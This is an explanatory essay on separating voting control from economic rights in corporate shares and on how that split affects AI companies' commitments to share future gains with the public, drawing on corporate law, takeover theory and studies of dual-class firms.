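# Separating voting control from economic rights in AI benefit arrangements

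## What a share contains and what a sharing commitment needs from it

A share in a company normally gives its holder a vote on who runs the company and a claim on the money it makes. Corporate law lets a company separate the two, so that one person holds the votes and another collects the profits. Founders have long used this separation to raise money without giving up control. Some AI companies have used it to give votes, part of the profits, or both to a body that is supposed to act for the public.

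People who build advanced AI often say it could produce enormous wealth, and some companies have promised to pass part of it on. A *sharing commitment* is a promise by a company or its owner that part of the gains from advanced AI will go to the public. It may fall due decades after it is signed, when other people own and run the company. Whether the public receives the money depends a good deal on who holds which rights attached to the company's shares.

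### What a share gives its holder

The law professor Velasco, in *The Fundamental Rights of the Shareholder*, sorts a shareholder's legal rights into economic, control, information and litigation rights. All four are weaker than a newcomer would probably expect.

*Economic rights*, or profit rights, are the claim on dividends, sale proceeds and whatever is left after the company has paid its creditors. Dividends are payments to shareholders out of profits. Shareholders generally cannot demand them, because the board of directors decides whether to declare a dividend and may reinvest all the profits instead. Velasco (2006) cites a 1999 count in which only about 21% of American public companies paid a dividend. Shareholders mostly expect to make their money by selling their shares for more than they paid. A fund that held shares for the public could likewise either wait for the board to declare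 a dividend or sell its shares.

*Voting rights*, or control rights, are the power to elect or remove directors and to approve or block major company decisions. They do not include the power to run the business. The board hires and supervises the executives, who make the daily decisions. Shareholders of a typical public company can also amend its bylaws (Letsou, *Shareholder Voice and the Market for Corporate Control*) and veto a merger, a liquidation, a sale of substantially all the assets or a change to the charter (the company's founding document). But they can veto only what the board proposes, and they cannot draft a merger themselves. Velasco points out that directors can sometimes avoid the vote, for instance by buying another company's assets instead of merging with it. Rodrigues (2026), in *Defending Shareholder Democracy*, argues that recent developments in Delaware, the traditional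 home of American corporate law, have weakened the veto further.

That leaves the election of directors as the most important vote. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, so someone with 51% of the votes can fill every seat on the board. A charter can change this by letting particular shareholders fill particular seats, which can allow a body with no money in the company to choose most of its directors.

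Information and litigation rights exist mainly to protect the other two. A Delaware stockholder may inspect board minutes and three years of annual financial statements, among other records, but must first show a proper purpose. A stockholder may also bring a *derivative action*, a suit on the company's behalf against directors who have harmed it. Any award goes to the company. Courts give directors wide latitude in these suits, and a company can sometimes narrow the right to sue. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that the company barred anyone with less than 3% of its shares from bringing a derivative action. In Law Week Colorado's *SpaceX IPO tests limits of shareholder rights as mega-offerings reshape public markets*, the law professor Ann Lipton says that shareholders have three rights,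 to vote, to sue and to sell, and that the SpaceX listing limits or eliminates all of them.

### Share classes

A *share class* is a group of shares with the same rights. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company create any number of classes, with full, limited or no voting powers and any special rights stated in its charter. A class can consist of a single share. The charter can also give votes to bondholders and take votes away from shareholders on almost any matter, except certain charter amendments that would harm the shareholders' own class.

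Texas law clearly distinguishes voting rights from economic rights. The Texas Business Organizations Code's *Classes and Series of Shares* requires a company's charter to authorise shares that together have unlimited voting rights, and shares that together receive the company's net assets when it winds up. The same shares can carry both rights, but they don't have to.

AI companies have used this freedom. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to list its shares in October 2026, its papers created five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale.

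### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance that benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, and the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

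This duty is weak. The statute assigns no weights to the three interests, so passing 0.1% of the company's gains to the public may be as lawful as passing on 30%. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, who cannot sue. Only stockholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A director's informed, disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require that.

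No Delaware court ruled directly on these duties for more than a decade, until July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision. A private PBC that needed money had borrowed it from two existing investors. Converting the debt into shares would raise their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, mainly for failing to test whether the market would offer better terms. In a conventional Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court dismissed the claims, holding that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests even when they sell control.

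The PBC form permits directors to protect the public's share but does very little to require it. Under the ruling, a board can turn down the highest bidder because that bidder would end the sharing commitment. It can probably also accept a bidder who would end it, so long as the directors are informed, have no conflict of interest and can rationally explain the balance they struck.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada PBC and dropped that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

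### Three forms of sharing commitment

The most exact proposal for a sharing commitment is a contract. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies pledge a portion of any extremely large future profits, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of earning such profits. The amount owed depends on a company's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It works like an income tax with brackets:

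| Company's profits as a fraction of gross world product | Portion of profits in this bracket owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they project gross world product will be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on its first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of gross world product. It owes 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. In total it owes $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the year's profit. World output today is above $100 trillion a year, so a signatory would owe nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit.

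The pledge is cheap to sign. If a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060, and then owed the same sum every year forever, the expected cost at a 10% discount rate would be about $649 million in present value. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues rest part of their legal case on this low expected cost, because American courts judge a corporate gift by how it looked when the directors made it. But because the signers give up almost nothing, the burden falls on whoever runs the company in 2060, who would owe nearly half a trillion dollars a year and have a strong incentive to look for a way out. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and think careful drafting would fix only some of the problem.

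A company can instead set aside equity for the public by issuing shares to a fund, which owns them from that day on. No formula has to be triggered and no later board has to approve a payment, although the fund's income still depends on dividends or on finding a buyer for the shares. Someone must also decide how to spend the money, and that person need not have any say in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) separates the question of who decides what Anthropic's public benefit fund gives away from the question of who holds the company's votes.

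The loosest form is a mission in the charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman. A mission like this can cover far more than money, including whether to release a dangerous model. But it specifies no sum or date, so nobody could prove in court that the company had underpaid.

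### Who is in charge when the payment falls due

A contract binds the company, and a new owner generally inherits it, though the people who signed it in earnest may be gone by then. Delaware companies generally elect directors every year. Boards can also issue new shares, and unless there is actual fraud, the directors' judgment of what the company received for them is conclusive. One financing round can therefore shift control substantially, as it did with the two lenders. A later board can propose removing a mission from the charter, and whoever holds enough votes at that point can approve the change.

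The two ways a commitment can lose its defenders that matter most here are takeover and capture. In a *takeover*, an outsider gains control of the company or its main assets, with or without the board's consent. In *capture*, the people meant to guard the commitment come to serve founders, investors, partners or themselves, which can happen without any change in legal rights. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that whoever supplies a young AI company with capital, computing power or expertise has informal power over its directors, and that even guardians who sincerely put the public first may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Large AI companies have such suppliers too. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. This doesn't show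 that Broadcom has pressured anyone, but a supplier that is also a possible lender and a shareholder has several ways to do so.

### Four cases and one example

A body that acts for the public can hold votes, profits, both or neither.

| The public's body holds | Example | What it can do | Where it is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choose directors who will honour the commitment | It has no money of its own in the company, so the public relies on its resolve |
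| Profits only | A fund with non-voting shares | Collect its part of any dividend or sale price, or sell its shares | Others decide on dividends, new shares and a sale |
| Both | The OpenAI Foundation | Choose directors and collect profits | One group of people can fail at both jobs |
| Neither | Beneficiaries of a Windfall Clause | Enforce the contract, if it gives them that right | They have no say over the company and own none of it |

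Comparing the cases in the first two rows is the clearest way to test which right does more for a sharing commitment. Suppose a Delaware PBC worth $1 trillion has promised the public 10% of its value, or $100 billion at today's price.

In design A, a public fund holds 10% of the equity but has no votes. Private investors hold the other 90% and elect all seven directors. In design B, private investors hold all of the equity and elect three directors. A trust with no equity elects the other four.

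Suppose a buyer pays $1,500 billion for the whole company. In design A, the fund automatically receives $150 billion, provided that the charter gives non-voting shares the same price as the rest. In design B, only the investors have shares to sell, so the public gets its $150 billion only if the trust's four directors make it a condition of the deal. Now suppose there is no buyer and the company reinvests all its profits for twenty years. The fund can only sell shares to a more patient investor, whereas the trust can install four directors who will start making payments.

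Delaware requires stockholders to hold at least 2% of a PBC's shares to sue its directors for failing to balance competing interests. The fund in design A, with 10%, is far above that threshold. The trust in design B might hold a single share of no financial value, so it could not bring that suit alone and would have to rely on its power to choose the directors.

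## How the gap between votes and profits changes a controller's choices

In design A, private investors choose the board, and in design B, a trust chooses most of it. Either could use that power in ways that cost the public money. How tempted they are depends partly on how much of the loss they would bear.

### What a controller will give up for a private gain

*Private benefits of control* are gains that a controller does not share with other holders. Many are financial, such as an inflated salary. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) also includes the satisfaction of pursuing a vision for the company, which a founder may value more than money.

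A controller can get private benefits through *tunnelling*, which *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) describes as moving assets and profits out of a company to the people who control it. *Unbundling and Measuring Tunneling* (Atanasov, Black and Ciccotello) distinguishes four kinds. The controller of an AI developer could divert its income, for instance by having it overpay for computing power from a company the controller also owns. The controller could also buy the developer's assets for too little, sell it assets for too much, or have it issue new shares to the controller for less than they are worth. Issuing cheap shares would shrink a public fund's percentage of the developer without taking any of the developer's cash.

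Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, work out how large a loss a controller will tolerate for such gains. Suppose the controller owns a fraction *a* of the profit rights and has enough votes that nobody can remove them. The company must choose between two projects. Project 2 is worth more in total, but project 1 brings the controller more private benefits. Each project's total value V consists of a private benefit B, which the controller keeps, and cash of V − B, which all the shareholders split. The controller therefore prefers project 1 if

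*a*(V₁ − B₁) + B₁ > *a*(V₂ − B₂) + B₂

Collecting the terms and dividing by *a* gives

V₂ − V₁ < ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × (B₁ − B₂)

The left side is the total value lost by choosing the worse project, and the last bracket is the controller's extra private benefit. At *a* = 10% the multiplier is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the controller will accept up to $9 of lost value for each extra $1 of private benefit.

For example, suppose the better project earns $100 million in cash, and the worse one earns $91 million plus a private benefit to the controller worth $1 million. A controller with 10% of the profits gets $10 million from the better project and $10.1 million from the worse one, so they choose the worse one, although it is worth $8 million less in total.

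| Controller's share of profits | Most total value the controller will give up per extra $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|
| 90% | $0.11 |
| 50% | $1 |
| 20% | $4 |
| 10% | $9 |
| 5% | $19 |
| 1% | $99 |

The danger in design A therefore depends heavily on who the private investors are. If one investor owns the whole 90%, most of the money they take by tunnelling is already theirs. If a founder with 10% of the profits holds all the votes, the public fund is much more exposed. At the limit in the table, that founder takes $1 privately while the company's cash falls by $10, and a fund with 10% of the equity bears $1 of that loss.

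The same incentive discourages a controller from selling assets or paying out money. Bebchuk and colleagues consider an asset that gives the controller private benefits worth 5% of its value. A controller with half the profit rights will sell it for any price more than 5% above its value, but one with a tenth will sell only for more than 45% above. The controller with a tenth gets only that share of whatever the company distributes, but all of the private benefit from what it keeps. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect such companies to hoard cash and hold back dividends, which would reduce the income of a fund that depends on dividends.

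These are predictions about incentives, and the next section covers what researchers have measured. Bebchuk and colleagues name two restraints on controllers, the law and reputation. Reputation restrains a controller who expects to sell more shares, because past abuses will lower the price. They cite the Russian firm Menatep, which was accused of stripping profits from an oil company's subsidiaries. When it bought a second oil company, shares in that company's subsidiary fell sharply. This restraint could be strong for AI developers, who raise money often, but it protects the public only when the public holds the same kind of shares as other investors. A founder who breaks a promise to give money away has not cheated investors, and may find it easier to raise capital afterwards.

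### Founders and trustees with no profit rights

As *a* approaches zero, the multiplier grows without limit. At zero the multiplier is undefined, but the original comparison still works. Its cash terms are zero, so the controller chooses the project with the larger private benefit, however much the company loses. A founder who kept all the votes but sold all the economic rights would be in this position.

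If a trustee has no shares and the rules bar them from taking private benefits, B is also zero. Both sides of the comparison then equal zero, so the trustee has no financial reason to prefer either project. This removes the founder's temptation, but it doesn't give the trustee a reason to choose well. The choice depends on things outside the formula, such as the trustee's sense of duty or the wishes of whoever can reappoint them.

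The bar on private benefits has to be almost complete. In the formula, a trustee with no shares bears none of the company's losses, so even the prospect of a well-paid job with a buyer outweighs any loss to the company. Trustees who care about the public are harder to tempt, but it can still be done. Suppose a trustee would give up $1 of their own money to get the public $10,000. Keeping a $100 billion commitment is then worth $10 million to that trustee. An investor group that would gain the $100 billion could easily offer more.

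*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, by Bebchuk and Kastiel, examines ways to make controllers keep a minimum fraction of a company's equity. Such a requirement makes sense for founders but would probably backfire with trustees, because owning shares would give them a reason to keep the company's value for shareholders as well as a reason to protect it. A trustee with 0.01% of the shares would lose about $10 million if the company gave $100 billion to the public.

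### Why separate votes are cheaper to buy

The gap between votes and profits also affects who gains control. Burkart and Lee (2008), in *One Share*, survey the theory, which owes much to a 1988 model by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

In a simple example, a company's shares are worth 100 in total under the incumbents. A rival would run it worse, reducing the shares' value to 80, but would gain 5 privately from control. If every share carries one vote, the rival must buy half the equity. Shareholders won't sell that half for less than its current value of 50, and it would be worth only 40 after the takeover. The rival would therefore lose at least 10 on the shares to gain 5 privately, so it doesn't bid.

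Now suppose that all the votes sit on a tenth of the equity. Even if the rival buys the whole voting class, it pays 10 for shares that will be worth 8. It loses 2 on the shares but gains 5, so it takes over. The voting shareholders lose nothing, because they sold at the old price. The other shareholders, who had no vote, see their holdings fall from 90 to 72. If a public fund among them held a tenth of the company's equity, its stake would fall from 10 to 8.

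This rival loses 20 cents on every dollar of shares it buys, so it can afford control only if it needs less than a quarter of the equity. Requiring a buyer to purchase a lot of equity protects the other shareholders. Design B removes that protection because the trust's votes come with no equity. Anyone who could buy those votes would lose nothing on the purchase, so any private gain would make it worthwhile. The trust must therefore rely on rules against transferring its votes and on trustees who refuse to cast them for a buyer.

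Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, derive conditions under which one vote per share, with a simple majority, is best for society. They also show that an entrepreneur free to choose would sell two securities, one with only votes and the other with only a claim on cash, even though this is not best for society. The takeover models that Burkart and Lee survey suggest why an entrepreneur might want to separate the two. When votes come with little equity, rivals bid mainly out of the private benefits they expect from control, and the sellers collect a higher price. But control may then go to whoever expects to extract the most. A trust also holds votes without cash claims, but rivals cannot bid for those votes if the trustees cannot sell them.

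One vote per share is not always better even for investors. When only one bidder appears, each small shareholder may hold out for the full value that the bidder would create, which leaves the bidder no profit and no reason to bid. Burkart and Lee describe models in which non-voting shares ease this problem, since the bidder has fewer shares to buy. They also cite a count in which 62% of American tender offer contests between 1971 and 1990 involved a single bid. (A tender offer is an offer to buy shares directly from their holders.)

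A larger problem here is that these models add up only what shareholders and controllers receive. Suppose a company is worth 100 and the incumbents plan to give 10 of that to the public, leaving the shares worth 90. A rival who would cancel the gift can make the shares worth 100 and will probably win under one vote per share. In the models this counts as a gain of 10, although the takeover has only moved 10 from the public to the shareholders. If the public instead owns a tenth of the shares, as in design A, the rival cannot cancel the public's claim simply by taking control, but may still tunnel money away.

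### Who decides what the contract left open

Writing down exactly what a company owes can only partly remove these temptations because, as Grossman and Hart (1986) explain in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, it is too costly to list every future decision in a contract. They call the power to make the remaining decisions *residual rights* of control, and hold that it belongs to whoever owns the asset. In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher later wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

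Hart applies this to an investor who puts money into a coal mine in return for a share of its profits. The manager might take a large salary, reinvest the profits instead of paying dividends, or stay on when someone else would do the job better. The contract is unlikely to cover all of this. Votes would let the investor limit the manager's pay or replace the manager.

A Windfall Clause has similar gaps. In 2060, someone will have to decide whether to count a huge computing outlay as an expense that year, and whether to license the best model cheaply to an affiliate that never signed the clause. No contract written today can list all such choices, so whoever controls the company in 2060 will make many of them.

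In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) distinguish ownership as residual control from ownership as a claim on profits. They argue that a firm can always get a share of another firm's verifiable profits by contract, and needs to buy that firm only if it wants control. If an AI company's profits were verifiable, meaning that a court could reliably measure them, the public could get its share without votes. The more easily a controller can hide or shift earnings, the less a right to profits is worth without votes.

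Votes can also move between holders as events unfold. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which control passes from managers to investors only in some circumstances. Hart also describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg that found this pattern in venture capital contracts, where the investor gets full control if the start-up performs badly and gives up most control rights if it does very well. A public fund would need roughly the opposite, since a windfall payment falls due when the company is extremely successful. A charter could, for instance, give the fund votes once profits pass a threshold, but the controllers would then have a reason to keep reported profits just below it. A missed dividend or an outside valuation might therefore be a safer trigger.

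VoxEU recounts that an argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to largely abandon the theory of residual rights in his later work. Roughly, they showed that people who can foresee how much they will gain or lose can in principle write a contract that gets them to reveal the relevant facts later, even if they cannot describe the events in advance. Ownership would then matter much less. This is a serious mathematical objection, but the public could rely less on such a contract, because someone would have to negotiate it on the public's behalf and then represent the public under it decades later.

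### Voting without a stake

A company's charter can separate votes from profits, but investors can also create this split themselves. In *The New Vote Buying*, Hu and Black (2006) coined the term *empty voting* for holding more votes than economic ownership. In an extreme case, the voter has a negative economic interest and gains by voting for something that lowers the share price.

*Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2007) collects more than 25 cases in which voting power differed from economic ownership. In one, the drug company Mylan agreed in late 2004 to buy another, King, in exchange for Mylan shares. Perry, a hedge fund, owned seven million King shares and wanted the deal to go through. It bought 9.9% of Mylan and used derivatives to cancel out any gain or loss on those shares. Perry then had 9.9% of the votes on whether Mylan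 should buy King but no economic stake in Mylan, and it would have profited more the more Mylan overpaid. The vote never took place, because Mylan dropped the deal over accounting problems at King.

An investor can also borrow shares just before the date that determines who may vote, and return them soon afterwards. In 2002, the fund Laxey Partners owned about 1% of the property company British Land but had over 9% of the votes at its shareholder meeting. If shareholders can end a sharing commitment by a vote, people who own very little of the company on the day they vote could therefore help end it. However, Hu and Black see possible benefits in borrowed votes, which can help outside investors challenge entrenched management.

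Founders can use similar tools to quietly reduce their own stakes. Hu and Black cite a 2001 study in which hedges by senior American executives cut their economic ownership by 25% on average. A founder who officially owns 10% of the profits but has hedged half of that stake has an *a* of 5%, and will give up $19 of value instead of $9 for a private dollar.

Under Hu and Black's definition, the trustee in design B is also an empty voter, although its position is public and everyone expects it to have no stake. A negative economic interest would make the trustee dangerous, for instance shares in a competitor or a promised fee from a buyer who wants the company cheaply. A ban on owning the company's shares would not prevent either of these.

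### An illustration: which design loses less?

The following numbers are invented to compare the two designs, using the $100 billion commitment from the first section. In design A, *p* is the probability that control of the company turns hostile to the public, and *d* is the fraction of its value that the fund loses if that happens. In design B, *q* is the probability that the trust fails, leaving the public with nothing. The expected loss is *p* × *d* in design A and *q* in design B, so design A does better when *p* × *d* is less than *q*.

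Suppose there is a 30% chance that control turns hostile and that hostile controllers would drain 40% of the fund's value. The expected loss in design A is then 12%, or $12 billion. The public should prefer the trust in design B if it has a 10% chance of failing, which makes its expected loss $10 billion, but should prefer the fund if that chance is 15%. A fund can be the better choice even when hostile control is twice as likely as the failure of a trust, provided the law keeps *d* low.

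A trust with a 2% chance of failing each year has a 33% chance of failing within twenty years, and the public receives nothing until the company pays out. A fund, by contrast, can sell some of its shares in the early years if it finds a buyer. The probabilities also depend on the design. Investors in design B gain the whole $100 billion if the trust collapses, so they have a strong reason to try to influence its trustees.

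Failures may also happen together. Suppose a company adopts both designs, so that the public fund loses money only if the trust fails and the investors who then take over are hostile. With *p* at 30%, *q* at 10% and *d* at 40%, the expected loss is 1.2% if the two events are independent. But the same shock could cause both, as when a company that is running out of money has to accept a hostile investor who insists on disbanding the trust. If every failure of the trust brought in hostile investors, the expected loss would be 4%, more than three times as high.

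The comparison also leaves out the trust's power to steer the company, which a fund without votes lacks. If steering adds just 5% to what the public receives whenever the trust works, and the trust has a 15% chance of failure, design B is worth 85% of $105 billion, or $89.25 billion. Design A is worth $88 billion, so the earlier result is reversed in favour of the trust.

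## Dual-class shares: founders with most of the votes

Founders of technology companies usually separate votes from profits with *dual-class shares*, which are two or more classes of ordinary shares with the same claim on profits but different numbers of votes per share. The founders keep the high-vote shares and sell low-vote shares to the public. Unlike the trust in design B, they normally own a sizeable part of the company.

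Dual-class shares have spread quickly. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class companies among the 90 that listed in the United States in 2025, or 41%, compared with about 10% since 1980. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 were dual-class. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) links part of the rise to cloud computing, after which founders in the affected industries, particularly those with venture capital backing, more often kept extra control. Advanced AI is expensive to develop, which ought to give investors more bargaining power, but they compete fiercely for founders who have worked at the leading laboratories.

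### How little equity a majority requires

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The founder has a majority when

10*x* > 1 − *x*

which means that *x* must exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%. With *n* votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Votes per founder share | Equity the founder must exceed to keep a majority |
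|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If they make up half of a company's equity, a founder with ten-vote shares needs just over 1/11 of the other half, or about 4.5% of the whole. Non-voting shares also let a company raise money with little loss of the founder's control. Google's parent, Alphabet, sold about $18 billion of new shares in June 2026, partly to pay for AI infrastructure, and half of those shares carried no votes. According to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the ten-vote Class B shares still had 58.8% of the votes afterwards, about a tenth of a percentage point less than before.

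A charter can remove the threshold for control of the board. At SpaceX, the Class B shares elect a majority of the directors as a separate class. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Elon Musk can fill those seats as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. He could therefore sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board, provided nobody else held more of the remaining Class B shares.

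### How founders lose their extra votes

High-vote shares commonly turn into one-vote shares when their owner sells them, as Alphabet's Class B shares do on any sale or transfer. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have 52.7% of the votes, but an outsider who bought all their Class B shares would get only about 10% of the votes. Conversion therefore prevents the cheap purchase of control described in the previous section. Founders can still vote for a merger, in which the buyer acquires every share and no longer needs the extra votes.

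A *sunset clause* replaces the dual-class structure with a single class of shares after a trigger such as a set date, the founder's death or departure, or a fall in the founder's stake below a set level. Neither Alphabet nor Meta has a fixed end date for its structure. Investors at both companies have asked them to phase in one vote per share within about seven years. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote* and Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reproduce these proposals.

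The founders' votes decide these proposals too. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes for the change and 3.65 billion against at the company's May 2026 meeting. If Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, cast all his votes against it, about 85% of the other votes were in favour. The proposal also failed at Alphabet in 2025, although its backers calculate that 98% of the Class A votes unaffiliated with insiders supported it.

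Stock exchange rules are also looser for a company whose founder holds most of the votes. Nasdaq normally requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, and requires independent directors to oversee executive pay and nominations. It exempts a *controlled company*, in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. SpaceX said it would use such exemptions. This matters because independent directors may be the only people inside a company with the standing to object when a founder drops a promise to the public. Fortune also reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so his removal would require his own vote.

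### Votes and equity at Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Thinking Machines

| Company | Controller | Votes | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% |
| Alphabet, April 2026 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | More than 9% |
| SpaceX, on its 2026 listing | Elon Musk | 82.4% | Roughly 40% to 50% |

The Meta figures come from the share counts that Meta (2026) published before its annual meeting. Alphabet's figures are harder to work out because its table of holdings leaves out non-voting shares. Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026) lists about 360 million non-voting shares held by Brin, which brings his stake to about 6% of the company. If Page holds non-voting shares in the same proportion, the two together own about 12%.

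The figure for Musk's share of the votes is an estimate from SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* for a listing at $135 a share. Fortune put his equity at 42%, using a figure from before the prospectus. investingLive (2026) reports that before the listing he held 12.3% of Class A, 93.6% of Class B and 85.1% of the votes, which implies that he held about half of all shares. Such counts can include shares that a person has the right to acquire but does not yet own, so 42% may be closer to his economic stake.

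Of the three companies' founders, Musk has the firmest control but also the smallest gap between his share of the votes and his share of the profits, relative to his stake. Under the formula in the previous section, a controller with 42% of the profits would give up at most about $1.40 of the company's value for an extra $1 of private benefit. For Zuckerberg, with 13.5%, the limit is about $6.40.

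Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, has an even more unusual arrangement at her AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas report in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that the terms of a $2 billion funding round gave her board vote the weight of all the other directors' votes plus one. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the other four directors one each. Palazzolo adds in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* that this effectively lets her veto acquisition offers, executive dismissals and executive pay.

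Fortune (2025) reports that the founding team's shares also carry 100 times the normal votes, so the team could keep a majority with about 1% of the equity. Dual-class shares usually let a founder replace directors who disagree, but Murati can outvote them without replacing them. An investor named Okike told the magazine that this control defeats the purpose of a board, since the other directors no longer matter in decisions such as when to sell the company.

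### What researchers have measured

If the theory in the previous section is right, a wider gap between votes and profits costs other shareholders money. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) tested this on 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. Relative to the book value of their assets, companies were worth more when the largest shareholder had a larger claim on profits, and less when that shareholder's votes exceeded their profit rights. Many of these gaps arose through chains of companies that owned one another, so the result applies only loosely to an American founder with ten-vote shares.

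*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the profit rights. Company value again rose with insiders' profit rights and fell with their votes. But founders choose their share structure, and whatever leads them to want extra votes may also affect the company's value. To separate that influence from the effect of the share structure itself, the paper used characteristics that predict a dual-class listing but should not otherwise affect later value, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimates stayed similar but became less statistically certain.

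In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) found that as the gap between insiders' voting rights and economic rights widened, chief executives earned more and made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value more often. Investors also placed a lower value on each extra dollar the company held in cash or spent on investment, presumably because they expected to receive less of it.

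Founders' pay accounts for little of what founder control can cost other shareholders at the large AI developers. Zuckerberg received about $25 million from Meta in 2025, nearly all of it for security and private aircraft, while the company earned about $60 billion. Alphabet paid about $1.6 million over fifteen months to a hangar company that Page, Brin and former chief executive Eric Schmidt own. Other shareholders can lose far more when a founder spends tens of billions on a project they would have stopped, and the company would not have to disclose that spending as a payment to the founder.

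Age also seems to matter. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones between 1980 and 2015. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but on average this advantage disappeared within six to nine years.

Among 9,253 companies that listed between 1980 and 2024, Ritter found higher returns for those with dual-class shares than for those with a single class, at least early on. He measured returns from the end of the first trading day until three years later, or until the company delisted if that came sooner.

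| Type of company | Average return | Return relative to similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 42.7% | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 19.7% | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 22.9% | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 17.0% | −13.8 points |

These figures are weak evidence that founder control causes better performance. Founders with the most promising companies can demand the most votes. The sample also has only 309 dual-class technology companies, so a few huge successes can raise the average a lot. Investors may have paid less at the start for shares with few votes, in which case they would earn a normal return even if founder control made the company less valuable. And three years is too short to show the decline that Cremers and colleagues found.

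### Should founder control expire?

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) makes the main theoretical case for founder control. A founder may see value in a plan that investors cannot yet observe or verify. If investors had the votes, they might reasonably replace the founder before the plan succeeds, given what they know. Control lets the founder continue, and if the plan works, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares. This shared gain distinguishes the founder's *idiosyncratic vision* from a private benefit. Goshen and Hamdani still want the law to protect investors against self-dealing, but they would leave business decisions to the controller.

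Alphabet's board similarly argues that the company's share structure insulates it from short-term pressure, which has let it make large, risky investments, including its early work on AI.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that although a founder may be the best leader when a company lists, this does not justify permanent control, because the founder's advantage tends to fade as markets change and the founder ages. The founder may also sell shares while keeping a majority of the votes, which worsens their incentives and leaves them little reason to give up control voluntarily. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend them.

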